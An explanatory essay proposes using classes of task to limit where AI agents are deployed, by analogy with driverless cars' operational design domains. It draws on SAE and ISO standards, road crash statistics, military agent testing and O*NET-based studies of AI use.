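# Task classes as limits on where AI agents may be deployed

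## AI agents, tasks and operational design domains

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read and change things outside itself. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and the same model can do all of these. Whoever deploys an agent must decide what work it may do. One way is to permit some kinds of task, such as coding and data analysis, and exclude others, such as web browsing or anything that moves money.

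The manufacturer of a driverless car states the conditions it designed the car for, and the type of road is one of the main ones. Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Whether classes of task could limit where AI agents are deployed, as types of road do for driverless cars, depends partly on what an ODD is and partly on what people mean by "task", which has several meanings.

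### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the ordinary software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input, and it may stop for a person's approval. The scaffold supplies the tools, and sometimes extras such as a memory. On each pass through the loop, the agent plans a next move, acts with a tool and observes the outcome. The study counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop, which lets it change its approach when a first attempt fails, so a model that answers a single prompt does not qualify.

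In this invented example, an online shop runs such an agent, called the retail agent, for its customers. The agent answers questions about orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds of up to 100 euros. A customer writes that a 40-euro lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The model first outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input: one lamp, 40 euros, delivered on Tuesday. The model then outputs a request to refund 40 euros. The harness runs that too, the payment system returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

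That exchange took two tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and nobody scripted their order. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses at each step whether to call a tool, which one, and with what inputs, and every result remains visible to the model and influences later steps. The shop therefore cannot list in advance every sequence of steps its agent will take, so it can only limit what those steps may be for or what they may do.

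Hong and colleagues also distinguish two types of agent. A general-purpose agent helps with an open-ended range of tasks and has a broad set of tools. Their examples include ChatGPT's agent mode, which can observe a screen and control the keyboard and mouse, and Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands. A domain-specific agent has a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. An airline's support agent, for example, may be able to look up tickets and issue refunds, but it has no internet access and cannot run its own code. The retail agent is also domain-specific.

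The choice of tools for a domain-specific agent already rules out most of what it should not do, while a general-purpose agent's tools rule out very little. Rules are also easier to write for domain-specific agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for agent security and safety. Only a few had rules precise enough to check, and all of those concerned domain-specific agents. General-purpose agents also perform better in some fields than in others. Reid and colleagues say they are strong in software engineering because a program can check the output and errors show up quickly. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where checking an answer takes a qualified practitioner.

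### What an operational design domain contains

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent.

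One of SAE International's examples is a system that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good. Another drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) groups such conditions into scenery (fixed features, including road type), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (the traffic and the vehicle itself).

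A feature has only one ODD, which may contain many conditions, and all of them have to hold at once. A car on a permitted road is still outside its ODD if the weather is outside the permitted range. If the idea carries over to agents, a list of permitted tasks would be one condition among several, along with limits on the systems the agent may touch or the customers it may serve.

An ODD matters most at levels 3 and 4. Systems at levels 1 and 2 also have limited ODDs, but they handle only steering, speed or both, while a human driver watches the road and can notice when conditions change. At levels 3 and 4 the system does all the driving and nobody has to watch the road, so the system must detect changes such as fog or the end of the motorway. To do that, it needs a stated set of conditions to check against. SAE International describes all level 3 and 4 features as built to monitor and enforce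 their own ODDs. As the limit approaches, a level 3 system requests that a person take over, and that person has to be ready to do so. A level 4 system doesn't need anyone to be ready, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if nobody takes over.

By definition, a level 5 system is not limited to an ODD. It can drive wherever in its region, and in whatever road conditions, a typically skilled human could. A white-out snowstorm would stop it, as it would a person. ISO means the same thing when it calls the level 5 ODD "unlimited".

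SAE International notes that a manufacturer may limit an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. For example, the shop set the retail agent's refund ceiling at 100 euros to cap its losses, although the model could request a refund of 5,000 euros just as easily.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is the set of real conditions a vehicle will meet where it is deployed. The target domain is often wider than the ODD, and when it is, the vehicle needs a way to fall back safely. This distinction will matter more for agents than for cars. The retail agent's target domain is about as wide as it could be, since customers can type anything into the chat window.

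### Autonomy as a separate choice

SAE International treats a feature's level of automation as independent of its ODD. The level describes how the system and the human divide the work, and the ODD describes where and when the feature is designed to operate. A higher level therefore doesn't mean that a car can handle more conditions. Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on closed tracks where little can go wrong, while a level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature has to give both its level and its ODD, a pair that SAE International calls a usage specification.

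In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capabilities and where it operates. Each of their five levels corresponds to a role for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

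The paper follows one imagined agent through all five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, the tools, the computer it works on and the request the same. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan and does some of the work. As a consultant, the user leaves the planning to the agent but gives feedback on it. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. As an observer, the user receives a finished report and can only read the logs or press an off-switch along the way. These are sketches rather than experiments, but they show that an agent can do the same task at any level of autonomy, from the lowest to the highest.

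Level 5 is the top level in both schemes, but it means different things. In driving, it means no limit on conditions, because SAE International included the ODD in its scale for simplicity. Feng and colleagues use it to mean only that the user has no part in the work, so an agent that does just one narrow calculation could be at level 5.

The task does not fix an agent's level of autonomy, but it does affect which level is sensible. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver role for work with many small decisions where errors do little harm. Their scheme needs some adjustment for a deployment like the retail agent. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. Letting customers approve their own refunds would protect nobody, so the approver would have to be someone at the shop.

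### From cars to AI systems in general

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed ODDs for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most algorithm audits examined a system's general properties and ignored the setting in which it was used. This makes risk intractable to assess for a model that can do almost anything. Risk combines how likely and how severe a harm is, both of which depend on the application, and a general model has too many applications for anyone to go through. Khlaaf drew a comparison with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

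The remedy was to define the operating envelope first, then assess risk within it separately for each intended use. The same risk can have different sources and consequences in different applications. For example, a misread date might cause a shop's customer to miss out on a refund, or a patient to miss a dose of medicine.

SAE International's conditions, such as weather, don't help describe the operational envelope of a chatbot. Khlaaf defined five new categories, each with example subcategories, and made them fields in a hazard table. One example entry covers a classifier that detects skin cancer in images.

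| Category | What it records | Entry for the skin cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application/Domain | The field of use, with 17 examples such as law, finance and human health | Human Health |
| Users/Agents | The people involved, from end users to those who label the training data | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system concerned, such as its data, model or interface | Data (training) |
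| Protected Characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or race | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money or staff | Data |

Other fields describe the hazard. Its source is the model's training, because the dataset does not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is using the classifier on skin that is not white, and the potential effect is that it misses a cancer or labels one benign. Khlaaf rates the risk 2B, where 2 stands for "critical" (the second of four grades of severity) and B for "probable" (the second of five grades of frequency). Assessors would then enter mitigations, rate the risk again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remained. The 2B rating is an example of how to fill in the form, not a measurement, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem for AI systems.

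Application/Domain, the first category in the list, comes closest to listing tasks, but its entries are sectors. "Human Health" covers both reading a scan and booking an appointment. The retail agent would fall under "Manufacturing and Commerce" whether it was answering a question about a parcel or paying out money, and the shop would surely want to treat those tasks differently. The later categories are less like operating conditions in the carmakers' sense. The table includes race and money mainly because someone could suffer harm in those areas, which is more useful for finding hazards than for stating where a system may run.

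More recent proposals deal with agents directly. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) extends the ODD from what a system can do to what it has permission to do. In its example, a robot can get through a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital's rules forbid it to enter at certain hours. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" for agents inside companies, which specifies the actions an agent may perform separately from the subject domains it may reason about. Khlaaf's table lacks this separation, which is necessary for agents with tools because the same domain can contain both harmless and harmful actions.

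### Four things called a task

Sectors are too coarse, and the obvious replacement is tasks. In everyday speech, "task" can mean at least four different things, and the case of the broken lamp involves all of them.

The customer's goal is to get the money back, or perhaps just to own a lamp that works. The work belongs to the occupation of customer service representative. The agent's activity is issuing a refund, and the single tool call sends an order number and an amount to the payment system.

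A limit based on goals would be hard to apply, because customers do not always state their goals and one goal can lead to several activities. For example, a replacement lamp might have satisfied this customer as well as a refund. Occupations are too broad, because a human representative may also negotiate over complaints or make exceptions to policy, and the shop gave its agent neither job. Tool calls are too narrow. The retail agent looks up an order when it answers a question, changes an address or pays a refund, so the lookup alone does not show which of these it is doing.

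In the terms that follow, "task" means the activity itself. A task class is a named group of tasks that a deployer treats alike when limiting, testing or supervising an agent. A task taxonomy is an ordered list of such classes, usually with broad classes divided into narrower ones. The task bound is the part of a deployment's stated limits that names the classes of task the agent may perform. SAE International made a similar distinction for driving. Its "dynamic driving task" covers operating the vehicle in traffic but excludes choosing the destination and when to travel, which belong to the purpose of the trip.

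The retail agent's task bound covers three classes: order questions, changes of delivery address, and refunds up to 100 euros. A customer's question about which of the shop's lamps would be safe in a nursery falls outside all three, even if the customer asks it in the same chat as an order question.

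## What road type does for a vehicle and what a task class would have to do

The retail agent's task bound consists of three short phrases. A carmaker's limit can be as short as "motorways only", yet it excludes pedestrians, cyclists and much else without mentioning them. Whether "refunds up to 100 euros" can also exclude things it doesn't mention depends on why the road limit does.

### Where road type sits in the standards

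Two standards list the conditions that can go into an ODD. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out the British list, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as PAS 1883. The draft of the international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2022), has much the same structure.

Both standards put road type three levels down. Scenery includes the drivable area, along with features such as junctions and special zones. The drivable area has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, an edge and a surface. The standards call road type "drivable area type" because some automated vehicles, such as low-speed shuttles, run on pedestrian paths.

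Khastgir lists seven road types: motorways, radial roads (A-roads), distributor roads (B-roads), minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. A motorway is a high-traffic road closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. Khastgir divides motorways into those with and without active traffic management, and requires each road type to have its own speed limit or limits.

A manufacturer can state its operational design domain (ODD) at any level of detail, but a broad entry covers everything beneath it. If the manufacturer writes "motorways", the ODD includes both kinds of motorway. ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, under 2.5 millimetres an hour. Its manufacturer has to state that limit, because "rain" would include downpours. One condition can also depend on another, so a system might have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Neither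 standard ranks road type above the other conditions.

### One limit: UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The text in the legal database Lexploria restricts the system to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that have, by design, a physical separation that divides opposing traffic and stops other vehicles from cutting across the car's path.

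That sentence describes features of a road instead of naming a class. In Khastgir's terms, it combines a type (motorways bar pedestrians) with a geometry (divided or undivided). A dual carriageway open to cyclists doesn't qualify, and neither does a two-way tunnel that bars pedestrians and cyclists but has only a painted line between opposing lanes. An ordinary motorway meets both requirements, so the system can do without much of the skill needed to handle pedestrians, head-on traffic and crossroads.

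GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that the regulation first applied to speeds of up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. The amended text hosted by MarkLines keeps the same restriction on roads, so regulators were able to raise the maximum speed without changing which roads were permitted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt systems already approved under a newer, general UN regulation on automated driving.

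Regulators can rely on a restriction like this because a type of road does five things:

1. It has a shared public definition. A carmaker, a regulator and a driver mean the same thing by a road closed to cyclists, and anyone can look up whether a given road is closed.
2. It predicts hazard. Some types of road have far more crashes or deaths per mile than others.
3. It lets test evidence carry over. A system that copes with some motorways will probably cope with others, because their builders followed similar design rules.
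4. The vehicle can tell which type it is on, by looking up its position on a map.
5. Changes of type come at known places. A car leaves a motorway by a slip road, so the system can ask the driver to take over before it gets there.

### How well road type predicts harm

Hazard is the easiest of the five to check with numbers. The crash rates in the table come from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) report *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates* (2025). The national death rates are the deaths in the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) divided by the mileage in FHWA's *Functional System Travel* (2025). All rates are per 100 million vehicle miles.

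| Measure | Class of road | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Texas, 2023 | Interstate | 151.01 | 51.01 |
| | US highway | 186.48 | 68.57 |
| | State highway | 219.88 | 90.82 |
| | Farm-to-market road | 258.51 | 117.10 |
| Deaths, United States, 2024 | Interstate | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| | Minor arterial | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| | Major collector | 1.15 | 2.24 |
| | Local road | 0.60 | 1.57 |

Within rural Texas, the class of road predicts crashes well. Farm-to-market roads, the state's secondary highways, had more than twice the crash rate of interstates. The four classes of road rank in the same order in urban Texas, but the order breaks down when rural and urban roads are mixed. An urban interstate had three times the crash rate of a rural one, and a higher rate than a rural farm-to-market road. A carmaker that limited its system to interstates to avoid crashes would therefore also have needed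 to specify whether the road was rural or urban. The newer figures in TxDOT's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates 2025* (2026) show the same pattern, with interstate crash rates of 47.26 in rural areas and 143.95 in urban ones.

Counting deaths instead of crashes changes the ranking. Nationally, rural interstates were deadlier than urban ones in 2024. In Texas, the same division gives 0.89 deaths on rural interstates and 0.74 on urban ones, so rural interstates had the higher death rate despite having a third of the crashes. A crash on a rural interstate in Texas killed roughly three and a half times as many people, on average, as one on an urban interstate, although this compares crashes in 2023 with deaths in 2024. Even urban local streets had a slightly lower death rate than rural interstates, though that comparison is less certain because states estimate the mileage on local roads from models.

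The newest national estimates show the same pattern. In 2025, rural interstates had a higher death rate than urban ones in every month except June, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), which covers all roads rather than just interstates, gives some reasons for the wider gap between country and city. In rural fatal crashes, 72 percent of drivers were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, while in urban fatal crashes, 66 percent were on roads with limits of 50 mph or less. Vehicles leaving the roadway accounted for 63 percent of rural deaths and 36 percent of urban ones.

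Which roads are safest therefore depends on which harm is counted. An insurer that pays for dented bumpers and a regulator that wants fewer deaths could reasonably choose different roads. These rates also reflect mostly human driving, and an automated system may do badly at things that people find easy. Road type is a good predictor of hazard, but using it still requires choosing which harm to count and checking whether the rates hold for automated driving.

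### Five tests for a task class

Each of the five functions of road types can serve as a test for task classes. No standard sets pass marks for these tests, so the ones below are proposals.

Task classes need definitions that different organisations apply in the same way. To test this, people from different organisations use the written definitions to sort the same real records without conferring. The classes pass if the sorters nearly always agree, including on the rare and costly classes. In an invented example, a shop's manager and an outside auditor each sort 200 old chats and agree on 188, or 94 percent. All 12 disagreements are about refunds, because the manager counts store credit as a refund and the auditor does not. Both labelled only 8 chats as refunds, so they agree on 8 of the 20 chats that at least one of them put in that class. That is 40 percent, so the refund class fails.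 Adding a sentence about store credit to its definition might be enough to fix it.

To test whether task classes predict hazard, the deployer first names a harm and a unit of work, such as euros wrongly paid per thousand requests. The classes pass if their rates differ clearly and if a ranking from one company or period holds up in another. Roads set a demanding standard. In the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics table *Motor Vehicle Fatalities, Vehicle-Miles, and Associated Rates by Highway Functional System*, interstates have the lowest death rate in both rural and urban areas in every year listed between 1980 and 2015, even though the overall rural rate fell from 4.40 to 1.84 and the order of the other classes changed. Task classes that predict harm only in combination with a second variable, such as whether the agent works on live records or a copy, can still pass, but the limit has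 to state that variable too.

To check whether evidence carries over within a task class, the tester measures how often the agent fails on one sample of tasks, then on tasks of the same class from another source. The class passes if the second failure rate falls within a margin the tester set beforehand. Success on the first sample alone can mislead. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent tests without a failure, so a clean run of 300 is good evidence of a rate below 1 percent, but only for tasks like those in the sample. If all 300 were refunds for broken goods, they would reveal little about refunds for parcels that never arrived.

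**Recognition.** A person or program has to identify the task class before the agent takes any action that has an effect. The class passes if two kinds of error, letting forbidden work through and refusing permitted work, both stay below set limits. Testers should measure the two separately, because a system that refuses everything never lets forbidden work through. They should also test disguised requests. Few people would alter a road to fool a car, but customers may have good reasons to make a forbidden request look permitted.

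**Known transitions.** Under the ISO draft, a vehicle should forecast the edge of its ODD early enough to respond. The draft recommends testing the system inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to start. A task class passes if every move into another class can be detected before the first action of the new kind, at a point where the agent can stop or hand over. Agents can usually pause more safely than cars. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second and cannot simply halt in its lane, whereas a harness can usually hold a refund for an hour without hurting anyone. But an ordinary chat has no equivalent of a slip road, which shows in advance where the change will come.

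### Why roads pass, and what could do the same for tasks

Road types have these properties because people design and regulate roads to have them. On a motorway, engineers build the barriers and slip roads, the law bans cyclists, and signs mark where the rules begin. A road type is partly a set of rules that everyone on the road has to follow. Khastgir's definition of a motorway includes a prohibition, and every type has a speed limit.

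The Texas figures suggest how much a road's construction affects safety. On urban roads with four or more lanes, TxDOT recorded 328.74 crashes per 100 million vehicle miles on undivided roads and 163.41 on divided ones. The corresponding rural rates were 100.96 and 56.00. Divided roads often have fewer junctions, so the divider probably does not explain the whole gap.

Calling a task "data analysis" puts up no comparable barriers and obliges nobody to do the work in a particular way. A standards body could publish definitions, companies could pool records of what went wrong and how much work their agents did, and legislators could attach duties to particular classes. Those steps would help define the classes and provide evidence of their hazards, but recognizing a task's class and handling transitions between classes need something built into the software.

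The shop could do some of that building itself. Its customers now ask for refunds in the same chat as everything else. Suppose the shop removes the refund tool from that chat and adds a button that opens a form. The form asks for the order number and the item, then starts a separate session in which the agent can issue refunds. The button works like a slip road, because refunds can begin only there. Removing the tool works like a barrier, because an agent in the ordinary chat cannot issue a refund, whatever the customer types. The shop no longer has to infer from the conversation whether a refund has begun.

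One drawback of this approach is that a customer who mentions a broken lamp in the middle of a chat has to start again on the form. The approach also suits domain-specific agents better than general-purpose ones, which use the same few broad tools for almost every class of task. Requests made through the same form may still differ in how safe they are.

### The objection from military command and control

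*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea of dividing an agent's behaviour into classes before testing it. The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and argues that agents weaken all eight.

One of these assumptions is that testers can divide or otherwise bound a system's possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Software testers often do this by *equivalence partitioning*, which means grouping inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and testing a representative of each group. With an agent, testers have to judge a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of steps through tools, memory and other systems, rather than a single output. Because each step influences the next, two requests that look alike can lead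 to very different behaviour.

Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that proposes two changes to a military deployment. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action, and so exposes the force when it is most vulnerable. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who partitions by type of action would put them in one class and might test only the harmless one. A longer list would not solve the problem, because although the army knows its units and the agent's data feeds, nobody has listed all the reallocations an agent could put together from them.

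The shop has a milder version of this problem. Two customers each use the form to claim 40 euros for a broken lamp, but one has made the same claim from four other accounts. The two refunds look identical to a tester who checks only the type of action and the amount.

The objection is strongest against the carry-over of evidence, which the paper also gives other reasons to doubt. Agents choose some of their information sources while they work, so testers cannot fix all the inputs beforehand. An agent with a memory can also behave differently a month later without a software update, so old test results may no longer apply. However, the paper is a review with imagined scenarios and does not measure how often agents behave differently within a class. It shows how a partition can fail, but not that every partition will.

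Nobody specifies roads completely either, which partly answers the objection. The ISO draft states that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet, and a pedestrian can still wander onto a motorway. Its approach is to define the boundary objectively and rely on the vehicle's fallback outside it.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if testing methods mature. Testers could define a bounded "mission envelope", judge the agent's whole path instead of just its final answer, measure how much repeated runs vary, and have software enforce some of the limits. For the shop, "the agent handles refunds safely" is too broad to support. A narrower claim would be that the agent reads the order first and refunds each item only once, to the original card,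 with software blocking anything else. Some evidence would still have to come from live use, so the paper recommends setting conditions under which test results expire and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The two military reassignments also resemble the two kinds of interstate. "Unit reassignment" groups them by action and leaves out what the unit is protecting and when, just as "interstate" leaves out whether the road is in a city. Adding the missing variable would separate them, but it is hard to know which variable to add. Texas can look for it in its crash records, while a shop with a new agent has no records of what its refunds have led to. It makes sense to start with narrow classes and widen them as evidence comes in, much as Khastgir expects an ODD to cover more conditions as development goes on.

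## Choosing a list of tasks to state the bound in

Narrow classes still have to come from some list of tasks. The everyday list includes tasks named for different kinds of things, such as coding (a product), web browsing (a means), customer service (a relationship) and data analysis (a method).

One session can therefore belong to all four. Suppose a manager at the shop asks a general-purpose agent why refunds for lamps doubled in March. The agent opens the courier's website to look for delays, writes a short program that sorts the refunds by cause, and drafts an apology to the customers who waited longest. The program alone counts as both coding and data analysis. If the shop permitted data analysis but forbade coding, sensible people could disagree about whether the agent was allowed to write the program.

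Everyday names for tasks, such as "browsing" and "contact with customers", can apply to the same task, just as a road type and a kind of weather can occur together. Types of road don't overlap like this, because no stretch of road is both a motorway and a minor road. A deployer can still use the everyday names as separate limits, with "no browsing" restricting the agent's tools and "no contact with customers" restricting whom it deals with. The task bound itself needs classes that all name activities.

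### How O*NET describes work

Anthropic and Microsoft have both sorted conversations with their AI systems using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET describes the same work both by occupation and by activity.

On the occupational side, O*NET's *Occupation Data* lists 1,016 occupations. O*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 statements in release 31.0. Each is a sentence describing a duty of the job, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. If people in two occupations do the same thing, each occupation needs its own statement.

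O*NET sorts work activities, which cut across occupations, into three levels, general (GWAs), intermediate (IWAs) and detailed (DWAs). One detailed activity is "Calculate costs of goods or services". O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 detailed activities. Each belongs to one of 332 intermediate activities, and each intermediate activity belongs to one general activity.

O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file contains 24,087 links between task statements and detailed work activities (DWAs). A statement can be linked to several activities, and each activity is linked to about 12 statements on average.

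The table uses a refund to show how the levels fit together. It starts with one of the 13 task statements that O*NET OnLine gives for customer service representatives, which is about resolving complaints "by performing activities such as exchanging merchandise, refunding money, or adjusting bills", and moves up to the broader levels. The detailed and intermediate entries are the closest matches in wording, and the counts for those two levels come from the previous release, 30.3.

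| Level | Number of entries | Where a refund fits |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1,016 | Customer Service Representatives |
| Task statement | 18,838 | Resolving complaints by exchanging goods, refunding money or adjusting bills |
| Detailed activity | 2,087 | Respond to customer problems or complaints |
| Intermediate activity | 332 | Respond to customer problems or inquiries |
| General activity | About 40 | Performing for or Working Directly with the Public |

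The level directly above the task statement no longer mentions money. At the most general level, O*NET 31.0's *GWAs to IWAs* groups the refund task's intermediate activity with presenting arts or entertainment performances and conducting amusement or gaming activities, so a limit stated there would treat refunds, concerts and casino games alike.

The occupation's detailed activities also include "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which describes a refund at least as well if the payment matters more than the complaint. A deployer who uses detailed activities therefore needs a rule for work that fits several of them. The cautious rule is to allow the work only if every activity it fits is on the permitted list.

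O*NET is designed to offer both routes. An archived O*NET description of its structure distinguishes descriptors that apply across occupations from those specific to one. The occupational route keeps the setting but groups very different acts together. Besides giving refunds, customer service representatives solicit sales and review insurance policies to decide whether a loss is covered. Permission to do "customer service representative tasks" would therefore allow the retail agent to decide insurance claims.

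Grouping tasks by activity puts similar acts from different jobs together but leaves out the setting. This suits an agent better, because an agent has no occupation and other parts of the ODD can specify the setting, such as whose orders the agent may handle.

International lists differ mainly in how they treat tasks. ISCO, the International Labour Organization's classification for labour statistics, groups whole jobs and mentions tasks in each group's description. ESCO, the European Commission's system, builds on ISCO and attaches skills and knowledge to each occupation. Its entries focus more on what a worker needs to be able to do than on the task being done.

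A limit that refers to O*NET also has to specify the release. According to its release notes, O*NET updated 208 occupations in release 31.0 and changed the detailed activities or their links for 205 of them. An activity can also move from one general activity to another. In the release 30.2 documentation, an example in O*NET's *DWA Reference* puts "Design industrial systems or equipment" under "Thinking Creatively". Release 31.0 puts it under drafting and specifying technical devices. A company that had permitted one of those general activities and forbidden the other would have changed its agent's permissions just by updating the list.

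### How Anthropic and Microsoft sort AI use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that sorts samples of Claude's use by O*NET task. The series grew out of *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), which drew on millions of conversations.

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) took a random million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Researchers prompted Claude to choose a label for each transcript, and their software reported only grouped results to protect users' privacy. Each task statement belongs to one occupation, so the task label also places a conversation in an occupation and a broader occupational group.

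Claude.ai conversations covered more than 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24 percent of the sample. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6 percent of Claude.ai conversations and about 10 percent of API records. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis for a week in February and found that the top ten tasks had fallen to 19 percent on Claude.ai and were 33 percent on the API. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations.

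Agents make these counts harder to interpret. An API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a session, and nothing links it to the records before it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many such calls, and the classifier labels them as distinct tasks. The figures therefore count pieces of jobs, and one long repair to a program may appear under several task statements. A permission system that labelled calls in the same way could approve the start of a job and block the middle.

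The occupational groups can also mislead. Between November and February, tasks from management occupations rose from 3 to 5 percent of Claude.ai use, and part of the increase came from answering customers' questions. A company that excluded "management tasks" might have meant bigger decisions than these. A task's group also doesn't show who is asking. In a mid-2026 report, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly used Claude for other things.

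That report also classified conversations by what Claude produced. The list has more than 30 types of output, and the most common are explanations (17 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent). It avoids the main fault of the everyday list because every class names an output. But it is hard to infer the purpose from the output. Of the plans and strategies, 44 percent were for work and 49 percent were for personal reasons. The list would also miss the main result of a refund, which is a change in the shop's bank balance, even if the customer also gets a message.

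In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft sorted 200,000 conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot by O*NET's intermediate activities. They labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. For example, a user who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it.

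The double label is useful for writing limits, because a permission to "operate office equipment" could refer to the user's activity or the AI's. Copilot could only explain how to print. An agent connected to the printer could do the printing, and its activity would then match the user's. Since a task bound limits the agent, the classes in the bound should describe what the agent does.

### How reliable the labels are

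Anthropic's January report introduced measures such as whether Claude completed the task and how much autonomy it had. To check them on Claude.ai, its researchers compared the classifier's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They discarded or revised classifiers that did badly and kept nine. Anthropic describes these nine as accurate in direction but warns against treating any of them as exact. The check covered the new measures and did not produce an error rate for the O*NET labels.

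The choice of classifier also makes some difference. Anthropic switched to a newer version of Claude between its September and January reports, and notes that different models can classify the same material differently, though the effects tend to be modest.

Some conversations get no label. In the mid-2026 report, the classifier found no output to name in 7 percent of them. Two chapters of the January report give different shares for the same occupational groups, which may be because some records had no O*NET label. Computer and mathematical tasks are 34 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 46 percent of API records in the first chapter, but 36 and 52 percent in the second. Office and administrative tasks are 13 percent of API records in the first chapter and 15 percent in the second. The second chapter's shares would be higher if it left unlabelled records out of the total. If that is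 the reason, about 6 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 12 percent of API records had no label, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

Errors like these matter less in a survey than in a permission system. Suppose that in one month a classifier labels 100 of the shop's refunds as address changes and 100 address changes as refunds. The errors cancel out, so the monthly totals are correct. But if the shop permitted address changes and forbade refunds, a permission system using the same labels would allow 100 forbidden refunds and block 100 permitted address changes.

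### A list made for human jobs

O*NET's own uses are closer to the survey. Temple University's library guide *O*NET Online* mentions career exploration, vocational counselling and personnel work such as writing position descriptions. None of these requires a statement to mark exactly where one duty ends and another begins. A job seeker can learn what a customer service representative does from a sentence that covers both refunds and exchanges. A company that allows its agent to do only one of them needs a separate statement for each.

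The wording also assumes a human worker. One task statement has the representative confer with customers "by telephone or in person", which, read literally, excludes the retail agent's chat window. Other statements don't specify the size of the job. Anthropic points out that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. An employer can rely on a new programmer to ask before reworking the codebase, but a written permission has to distinguish the two explicitly.

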